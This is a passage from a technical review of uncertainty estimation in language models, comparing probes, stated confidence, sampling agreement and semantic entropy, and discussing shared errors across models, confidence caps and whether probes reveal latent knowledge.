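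A probe on Llama-3-8B's final layer, trained on TriviaQA labels, also failed on SelfAware, where its AUROC was 0.44, compared with 0.72 on TriviaQA. The SelfAware test used a compressed copy of the model, but the uncompressed copy gave a similar 0.43. Probes on layers 8, 16 and 24 scored 0.63, 0.47 and 0.61. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73. Only 36 of Llama's responses counted as correct, and there was no particular reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to recognise a good refusal. All four datasets also called for short answers, whereas a long response can contain several kinds of error.

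### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) offer a cleaner test in *Too Consistent to Detect*, because their questions have answers. They call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models (up to 72 billion parameters) made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with equal numbers of each kind of error.

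| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition on self-consistent errors, because their entropy is zero and no correct answer can have less. The probe keeps the most information, although Tan and colleagues trained it on self-consistent errors from the same question set. It scored 0.74 when trained on science questions instead. When every other channel is at its maximum, the probe may be the only one that still varies usefully, so a middling probe score deserves attention.

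On hard questions, these errors can make up many of the answers a model confidently repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples that 53 people had collected with their own prompts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run.

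Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content before and after on only 56% of the questions. Some answer keys were also ambiguous or wrong. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%.

### Asking other models

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

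Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for Llama-3.1-70B. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently. Multiple-choice questions also make it easier for two models to choose the same wrong answer.

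The researchers then ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA. Even a small second model helped with Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.813 alone, below the original probe's 0.825, but combining the two probes' scores gave 0.845.

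Choosing a model from another family matters less than choosing an accurate one. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. The formula shows why lowering ρ has such a small effect. If both models have a 20% error rate, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving the second model's error rate and keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces them to 6.3%.

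Adding many models runs into a limit like the 1/r ceiling on correlated channels. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score for every question, made up of a shared part U and a private part:

Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) × private noise

The model errs when Z falls below a threshold τ, set so that this happens at its usual error rate. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong results. With unlimited models, the private parts cancel out in the vote and the majority errs whenever √ρ U is below τ. If Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the lowest possible error rate is therefore

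Φ(τ / √ρ)

For models that are each 80% accurate, τ is −0.84. At ρ = 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured on medical questions, the error floor is 12.8%. At ρ = 0.90, their figure for film reviews, the floor is 18.8%, barely below a single model's 20% error rate. Their best group of models had an error rate of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with about 16.9% for the best single model.

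This floor may be too optimistic. On a set of mathematics problems, Chen found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a Gaussian model fitted to every pairwise correlation. That is only 17 problems, however, and errors in the answer key or automatic marking would look the same.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of 305 multiple-choice questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models also lowered the vote's accuracy, since the average model scored about 75%. But a majority vote of 15 independent models, each 75% accurate, would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors account for most of the shortfall.

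Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answers. That figure is little evidence of knowledge, because each question has four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

Voting across models can still beat repeated sampling from one. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of other models chose among answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2. The panel's choices beat the most common sampled answer by 6.6 percentage points on GPQA and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

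### Retrieval, tools and people

Retrieval adds evidence that isn't stored in any model's weights. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained, so a vote among models couldn't be expected to settle them. Even with retrieval, the model has to find the right text and read it correctly, and the sources may contain popular misconceptions. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which commercial legal tools with retrieval answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time.

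A calculator or a program's test suite depends even less on what the model has read. Its main weakness is that the model usually writes the query, so if the model misreads the question, it gets a precise answer to the wrong problem. Tools also can't help with most questions of fact or judgement.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that people make more varied mistakes than models. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 pairs. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. By the formula for the effective number of channels, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and human annotators were worth 5.79. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the majority of 100 annotators defined the right answer.

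An outside source is best judged by how often it confirms unanimous errors, rather than errors in general. Suppose that 90% of unanimous answers are correct, so the odds are 9 to 1. If a second model confirms 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and raises the probability that the answer is correct to 0.94. If a search confirms 90% of the correct answers but only 15% of the wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability to 0.98. These rates are invented, but a few dozen unanimous errors would be enough to estimate the real ones roughly.

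### Capping the pooled probability

Without outside evidence, the pooled probability for a unanimous answer shouldn't exceed the share of such answers that are correct. First fix a strict definition of unanimous, for instance that all ten samples match, the stated confidence is at least 90 and the recalibrated probe score is at least 0.9. A loose definition would mix strong cases with weaker ones and set the cap too low for the strong ones. Then count the unanimous answers m in each subject, and the number k of those that are wrong. The earlier rule for capping a top score extends to

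cap = (m − k + 1) / (m + 2)

Of the 237 Llama-3-8B answers that passed both of Chauhan's checks, 35 were wrong, so the cap would be 0.85. The table uses invented counts for three subjects. Its last column is one minus the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate.

| Subject | Unanimous answers | Wrong | Cap | Cautious cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 200 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| History | 80 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
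| Chemistry | 30 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The cap for history answers lowers York's pooled confidence from 0.93 to 0.84. That is still above the earlier threshold of 0.8, so York goes to the user. The cap only makes the probability right for the group and can't identify York as one of the wrong answers. The cautious cap of 0.77 is below the threshold, so it would send York to the checker, along with every other unanimous history answer. The cautious cap suits a system that has to guarantee a limit on errors, while the ordinary cap is better for keeping the average penalty low.

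A Platt curve fitted to the pooled score doesn't limit confidence the way a cap does, because a rising curve approaches 1 as the log-odds increase, however many unanimous errors there are. Capping creates ties, so the uncapped scores are still needed to rank answers for review.

The labelled questions need the same format as the real ones. Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions in two forms, multiple choice and free response. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong in free response, but none in multiple choice.

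The labelled set also needs unanswerable questions if users ask them. Suppose 960 of every 1,000 questions have answers. The model's samples all agree on 480 of these, and 24 of those unanimous answers are wrong. If the samples also agree on an invented answer to 25 of the 40 unanswerable questions, the error rate among unanimous responses rises from 5% to nearly 10%.

Before setting the caps, someone should read every unanimous answer that the grader marked wrong, because a faulty answer key can cause the grader to mark correct answers wrong. The example has only 18 such answers.

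## Finding out why the channels disagree

A cap deals with answers that every channel scores highly. On many other answers the channels give different probabilities, and the cause of the gap can determine whether to draw more samples, search for a document, ask the user what the question means or decline to answer. Faults in collecting the scores can also cause a gap, so those need ruling out first.

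### Five checks, in order

1. Are the scores recalibrated on labelled answers from this task?
2. Do they all concern the same answer?
3. Is the gap larger than sampling noise?
4. Does it survive another format and another wording of the request?
5. Is the probe outside its training subject?

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90 in an answer, and six of ten samples match it. The gap between stated confidence and agreement is 0.30, about twice the agreement's standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) = 0.155. But if answers with a stated confidence of 0.90 are right only 70% of the time on this task, the recalibrated confidence is 0.70. Assuming for simplicity that the agreement needs no correction, the gap is then 0.10, about two-thirds of a standard error. This is no evidence of disagreement, because a model that gave this answer in 70% of all runs would produce six or fewer matches in ten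 samples 35% of the time. At the same agreement rate, a gap of 0.10 would reach twice its standard error with 96 samples.

Recalibration comes first because a raw gap can pass the later checks even when it mostly reflects miscalibration. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability, and it stayed higher for all five models when the researchers reworded the request. But Gemma 3 4B was right only 15.7% of the time, and the ECE of its stated confidence, 0.783, implies that it stated about 0.94 on average. Recalibration would lower that average to about 0.16 and remove most of the gap.

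The labelled answers have to come from the same task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied phrases such as "I think" in the answers of 13 models. For each phrase, they took the sentences containing it and averaged the share of further samples that did not contradict them. For new sentences from the same dataset, this average was off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. For sentences from another dataset, it was off by 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a map made from another dataset could easily create a gap larger than the one in the example.

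A system that averages stated confidence over several samples can easily fail the second check. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* averages it only over the samples that gave the majority answer, so both scores refer to the same answer.

Refusals cause a less obvious mismatch. A model that replies "I don't know" ten times has low confidence and perfect agreement, but it has given no answer for the two scores to measure. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares semantic entropy with verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful an answer sounds to a second model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between them was 0.59 on TriviaQA, where the model refused 5% of the questions, and 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43%. PopQA is also harder, so refusals may not explain the whole difference.

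Even a gap larger than the sampling noise can be ordinary, because calibrated channels with different evidence should differ on many answers. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, for example, a gap of 0.10 between recalibrated stated confidence and agreement would have been less than one standard deviation. The researchers expected gaps to depend on features of the question, such as its length or whether it contained digits or several named entities, but none of these predicted the gap.

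Rewording the request similarly shows how much the stated confidence depends on the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same answers of their own to 99 TriviaQA questions several times. One new prompt paraphrased the request, and another asked for the probability that the answer was wrong. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers, the rating crossed a threshold of 0.8.

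The only direct way to check the probe is to test it on a batch of labelled answers from the new subject. Chauhan's probe, which was trained on trivia, failed on unanswerable questions, so a gap between it and the other channels would not have been evidence about those answers.

### How closely stated and token-based confidence agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these two channels, covering ten tasks and 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On the eight tasks with a fixed set of options, the models stated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that number with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others.

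On individual items, the correlation averaged 0.135, so one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. When the researchers averaged each score over all the items for a given model, task and prompt, the averages had a correlation of 0.48. A model that states higher confidence on one task than another often has higher token probabilities on that task too, but its stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its individual answers have high token probabilities.

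The correlation is low partly because instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, often have token probabilities near 1 and state numbers near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. On the two tasks with free-form answers, the researchers used semantic entropy instead of token probability. The correlation for instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models was between 0.15 and 0.59 on TriviaQA, but at most 0.25 on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage.

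Instruction tuning changed the three main measures in different ways.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the channels | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the channels | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The rise in correlation just missed the usual level of significance, the rise in distance just reached it, and calibration clearly worsened. Someone who looked only at the correlation might conclude that instruction tuning had made stated confidence more trustworthy.

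Prompt wording also affected stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions they gave to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Praise raised the average stated confidence from 8.43 to 8.81 out of 10 and lowered its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised the average, to 8.61, and so did irrelevant remarks. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference. When the two worked examples in a prompt had the same confidence score, the models' stated confidence varied less and its correlation with token probability fell.

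### Association, closeness and calibration

Two scores are associated if they rise and fall together, and close if the gap between them is small. Token probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are perfectly correlated with stated scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, although the scores are always 0.3 apart. Two channels that vary randomly and independently between 0.88 and 0.92 are always close but have no association.

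Calibration compares a channel's scores with outcomes, so two calibrated channels can still disagree. Suppose each of two channels gives 0.7 to half of the answers and 0.5 to the rest, independently of the other. Answers are right 80% of the time when both channels give 0.7, 60% when they differ and 40% when both give 0.5. Half of the answers that one channel scores at 0.7 are in the 80% group and half are in the 60% group, so 70% are right. Both channels are perfectly calibrated, even though their scores are uncorrelated and differ on half of all answers. The disagreement doesn't mean that either channel is faulty, and pooling them is far more useful than pooling two channels that always match.

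Close agreement between channels can even hide a serious loss of accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, darkened photographs of food until the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that can process images, fell from 99% to 22%. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token probability by 0.06. Both stayed high, so checking for a gap between them would not have revealed the problem.

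On most other images in that study, both channels had a low ECE but sorted the answers very differently. With strong glare, for instance, AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. (The paper's headline comparison, 0.49 against 0.92 on clean images, rests on one wrong answer out of 100.)

### What a persistent gap may mean

If a gap survives the five checks, its direction narrows down the possible causes.

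| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next test | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stated confidence, low agreement | A stock high number; readiness to commit to an answer; an ambiguous question | Read the samples; ask for confidence in the rival answers | Resample, then ask for clarification if the samples answer different questions; otherwise retrieve or abstain |
| Low stated confidence, high agreement | A cautious style; justified doubt about a repeated error | Ask the model to verify the answer | Accept if labelled answers with this pattern are usually right; otherwise retrieve |
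| Probe far from the other two | A different training target; a reaction to the question's wording; an error that the other two share | Compare the probe with a question-only baseline on labelled answers | Ignore the probe if it fails; otherwise retrieve or send to a checker |

When a model states high confidence but its samples are scattered, the high number may reflect a readiness to answer that has little to do with the evidence, even though this pattern most resembles bluffing. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, stated confidence predicts whether the model will later stand by its answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

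Asking the model about rival answers helps to expose this. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* has the model produce alternatives to its answer and state its confidence in each one, then uses these numbers to scale down the original score. In a simple version, a model gives York 0.9 and Glasgow 0.8, which add up to 1.7 even though only one can be right. Dividing York's 0.9 by 1.7 lowers it to 0.53. If the model gives Glasgow only 0.1, the scores add up to 1 and York keeps its 0.9, so something else must explain why the sampled answers vary.

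Stated confidence can be low despite high agreement because of the model's style of wording. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how to bring on a sneeze. The samples consistently gave the right answer, to look into sunlight, but phrases such as "I think" and "not completely confident" lowered the verbal score, so agreement was the better guide in that case.

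The doubt can also be justified. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* finds signs that stated confidence includes a judgement of the answer that is partly separate from the answer's token probability. When the researchers asked a Gemma model to verify its answers, it confirmed 98% of the correct ones and 68% of the wrong ones. A confirmation is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct, and raises a probability of 0.70 only to 0.77. A rejection is 16 times as likely for a wrong answer as for a correct one, and lowers 0.70 to 0.13. These rates are for all answers, and the model probably rejects a smaller share of the errors it repeats in every sample.

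*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) recommends retrieval when the model may have stored a falsehood, but changing the prompt takes less work than setting up retrieval. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that 15% concluded the model needed outside knowledge. Most of those had never tested whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would remove the error.

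A probe that disagrees with both other channels may have learned to predict something else. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave five small model set-ups arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one earlier step with a wrong one. A probe trained to recognise the altered problems had an AUROC above 0.98, but it was close to chance at predicting which alterations would lead to a wrong final answer, because the models sometimes recovered from the error. A high score from this probe indicates an error in an earlier step, which is useful to know but different from the final answer being wrong.

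When Goel and colleagues used the probe to trigger a request to recheck the work or regenerate the previous step, the models spoiled correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones. Sending a flagged answer to a checker is safer than replacing it automatically. This result doesn't settle whether such a probe reveals knowledge that the model fails to express.

### Reading the samples for the cause

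An agreement score reduces ten samples to one number, but the wording of the samples may show why they differ. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some samples contain the name Robert Borden and the fact that he served until July. Others name Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The model has the facts, and the samples differ only because "in 1920" can refer to either part of the year.

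The researchers collected ten responses to each question and kept the questions whose responses had high entropy. A second model, o1-mini, used the responses to classify the cause of the spread as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. The researchers then clarified every question and sampled again. For Llama-3-8B on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, entropy fell by 37% on questions labelled ambiguous, 28% on those labelled as having both causes and 24% on those labelled as missing knowledge.

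The order was the same for both models tested and on a second question set, which supports the labels. But the differences were sometimes small. For GPT-3.5 on the second set, the reductions were 28%, 24% and 24%. Some of the reduction would have happened without any clarification, because questions chosen for an unusually wide spread in one set of ten samples tend to have a narrower spread in the next. Sampling the original questions again would have measured this effect.

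When knowledge was missing, the second model named the missing fact or concept, and a web search supplied a passage about it. On uncertain physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama-3-8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The passage may sometimes contain the answer itself, so the gain doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The researchers also inspected 40 of the uncertain physics and chemistry questions by hand. The model still got 23 wrong even with the passage, usually through errors in logic or calculation, which a calculator would help fix more than another document would.

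The system has to seek clarification, because models seldom point out that a question is incomplete when they answer it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models attempted 471 answers to questions with necessary context removed, and only 27 of those answers stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. Of the 471 answers, 52% were wrong. Hedges appeared in 27% of these wrong answers and 22% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

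### Does disagreement predict error?

The gap between the channels' scores adds information only if answers with the same pooled probability differ in accuracy depending on the size of the gap. It isn't enough that answers on which the channels disagree are wrong more often than answers that all channels score highly, since that is true almost by definition. In the earlier example of two independent channels that always give 0.8 or 0.2, only half of the answers with mixed scores are right, but their pooled probability of 0.5 already reflects this.

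To test this, add the size of the gap to the logistic regression from before:

p = sigmoid(c + w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + v|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|)

and see whether the Brier score improves on new questions. The absolute value is essential. The plain difference ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ can't improve the fit, because changing w₁ and w₂ has the same effect. If the channels' signals follow the normal distributions assumed earlier, v should be zero. A negative v would mean that disagreement is a warning in its own right, for example because it marks ambiguous questions.

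A rougher test, which needs no regression, is to compare the accuracy of answers with a small gap between channels and answers with a large gap, using only answers whose pooled probability is near 0.70. With 200 answers in each group, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of 0.046, so only an effect of nine percentage points or more would be distinguishable from sampling noise.

Ji and colleagues report that the mismatch between verbal and semantic uncertainty predicts hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. But their detector is a logistic regression on the two measures with no term for the gap between them, so it tests whether combining the measures helps and doesn't show whether their disagreement adds anything. Across three models and three question sets, the detector beat semantic entropy in every case, by an average of 0.055 in AUROC. Its average gain over the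 better of the two measures in each case was 0.018, and in one case it did slightly worse.

Refusals probably account for part of the larger figure. The researchers counted a refusal as no hallucination, and a refusal always sounds doubtful, so the verbal measure could detect these cases directly. The gain over semantic entropy was largest for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, where the model refused 37% of the questions. The verbal measure alone scored 0.757 there, while semantic entropy scored 0.534.

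When channels are weakly correlated, their differences may be informative or mostly noise. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated and token-based confidence had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when four models would abstain, even after controlling for the other. Abstaining is a different outcome from being wrong, though. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found almost no correlation between stated confidence and the consistency of AI agents' behaviour across repeated runs. Combining the two predicted failure no better than consistency alone. Stated confidence did about as well as chance or worse, so most of that disagreement was noise.

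## What disagreement shows about stated and latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is usable information about the right answer that a model's output doesn't express. A model may state high confidence in an answer that a probe scores low. Even if this gap remains after the five checks, it shows latent knowledge only if four claims hold, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
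|---|---|
| 1. The probe predicts correctness better than the stated confidence does | A comparison on new questions, after recalibrating both |
| 2. The activations contain information about whether the answer is right | Rival predictors, with no access to the activations, that do worse |
| 3. The model can use that information | An intervention that brings the information into the model's behaviour |
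| 4. The stated confidence fails to pass it on | Well-requested confidence in the same answers that still lacks the information |

The York example shows how easily this inference goes wrong. The stated confidence of 0.85 is higher than the probe's 0.665, which suggests unspoken doubt, but the hypothetical recalibration lowers the stated score to 0.60, below the probe's. Even a real gap would have shown less than it seems to, because a low score for York is evidence that York is wrong but not evidence for Glasgow in particular.

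### Better calibration without better ranking

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a court will hold a hearing. The model reads news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. The researchers trained a probe on the activations during the reasoning to predict whether the answer would be right.

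On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the stated probability 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Forecasts given a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those given 0.75 only 44% of the time.

The researchers call the overconfidence "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Their figures have a simpler explanation. Labelled forecasts taught the probe what scale to use, and nobody gave the stated probabilities the same help. A Platt curve fitted to those labels might have closed most of the gap without any activations. (Pooling the two channels would show whether they hold the same information, which equal AUROCs can't.)

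In the same study, probes did rank forecasts better for two general-purpose models, scoring 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which the probe could pick up. Without those cases, the probe's lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval of 0.069 to 0.149, and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero. The first claim in the table therefore holds for GLM-4.5-Air, is unsettled for GLM-4.7-Flash and fails for the specialised forecaster. The forecaster's prompt explains the Brier score and promises a reward based on it, which may be why its stated probabilities rank forecasts so well.

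Results on other models are also mixed. Xi and colleagues' probe on Qwen3-14B passes this test easily, because half of its lead over stated confidence came from better resolution. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of six models that write code, found no consistent advantage for probes over the models' own confidence.

### What the labels can teach a probe

A probe that has only learned which questions are hard gets much of its success from the labels it was trained on. If a model is bad at chemistry, its activations need only show that a question is about chemistry, and the probe can learn from the labels that the model often gets such questions wrong.

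In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem more thoroughly than most. They gave six open models 1,503 English definitions and 903 Chinese ones, asked for the word that matched each, and then tried to predict which words each model would fail to name. The table shows the range of AUROCs for four of the models in both languages.

| Predictor of failure | AUROC |
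|---|---|
| How often the other five models failed on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy of 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| The word's frequency, length and similar features, Chinese | 0.73–0.75 |
| The same features, English | 0.60–0.61 |
| Probe on the activations before the answer | 0.58–0.72 |
| Stated confidence from 0 to 100, with the stronger prompt | 0.50–0.59 |

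A probe of a model's activations predicts the model's failures better than its stated confidence does, which is close to chance. But other models' failures are a far better predictor than the probe, and in Chinese, even simple features of the word beat every probe. The probe may be detecting little more than how hard the word is for any model, so Xia and colleagues treat it as a useful warning signal but not as evidence of self-knowledge.

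The comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, because the frequency and length are those of the correct word, which the probe doesn't have access to. The probe could also add information to the stronger predictors, and a regression on all of them would show whether it does.

A probe can also rely on cues that are visible in the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusion of a logical argument. Ten features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The text features did better because the model's wrong answers were often fragments. When the researchers labelled answers by matching keywords, the probes looked better than they were and did about as well as the text features,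 because the labels partly depended on how the answer looked.

Probes that predict correctness are easy to find. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, but leaves open what the directions it identified represent.

### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri and colleagues also designed a test in which the text of an answer couldn't help show whether it was correct. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right on 50% of them.

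A probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The researchers held out each of the 30 logical structures in turn, training the probe on the other 29 and testing it on the one held out, so it couldn't succeed by memorising structures.

Part of that figure reflects how plausible the conclusions sound. Without the premises in the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817 overall and 0.933 on negated conclusions, since a negated sentence often looks odd by itself. The best evidence comes from conclusions that swapped the roles of two things, so both versions used the same words. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The model had evidently compared the conclusion with the premises, although its answers didn't reflect this.

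The information was also present much closer to the output than the probe's success suggests. The model's score for YES minus its score for NO, taken just before it answers, gives an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe. This difference favoured YES on every trial but tended to be larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Accepting a YES only when the difference exceeded a cut-off, fitted on other structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. This is the same correction as the shift b in Platt scaling.

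Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mostly by moving the scores to either side of the model's usual cut-off. This is good evidence for the third claim, that the model can use the information, because an ordinary prompt was enough to make the answers reflect it.

Whether this counts as latent knowledge depends on which channels are compared. The text alone gives 1,200 identical answers that no recalibration can separate, but most of the verdict can be recovered from the output probabilities without a probe. The probe beat the output scores by 0.076 for the smallest model, but by only 0.010 and 0.008 for the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A model that states 95 for every answer may have a similar problem. The equivalent check would use the probabilities of all the numbers it could have stated, instead of just the one it printed.

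The method doesn't find a hidden verdict in every task. When the same small model had to work out where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, it again always answered YES. This time the probe reached only 0.581, and the output scores reached 0.538. The model apparently hadn't worked out the answer internally either.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A model may doubt a wrong answer without having the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, test for the right answer directly, by asking whether a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones for the same question:

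K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

Recognising hard questions doesn't raise a probe's score here, just as it doesn't raise the within-question AUROC. One question given to Google's Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The six candidate answers, two correct and four wrong, make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

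| Score | BMW | BMW Group | Volvo | Volvo Buses | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0.012 | about 0 | 3/8 |
| P(True) | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.465 | 8/8 |

The table omits two wrong answers, Stellantis and "BMW engines". The model is overwhelmingly likely to say BMW, but the probe ranks both correct answers highest.

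Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's average K was 40% higher than the average K of the best score from the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama-3-8B, where P(True) did nearly as well as the probe. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the right answer had a probability below 0.01.

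The researchers compared the probe with token probabilities and P(True). They tried stated confidence scores early on but dropped them because they performed poorly. The result therefore shows that output probabilities miss some of what a probe can find, but it doesn't measure how much of that a careful request for confidence would recover.

In practice, choosing the candidate with the highest probe score improved accuracy only modestly, to 23.7%, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer and 21.2% for a single answer. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the right answer to the candidates. The third claim therefore remains unsettled for many of these questions, because the probe could recognise the right answer but the model never generated it.

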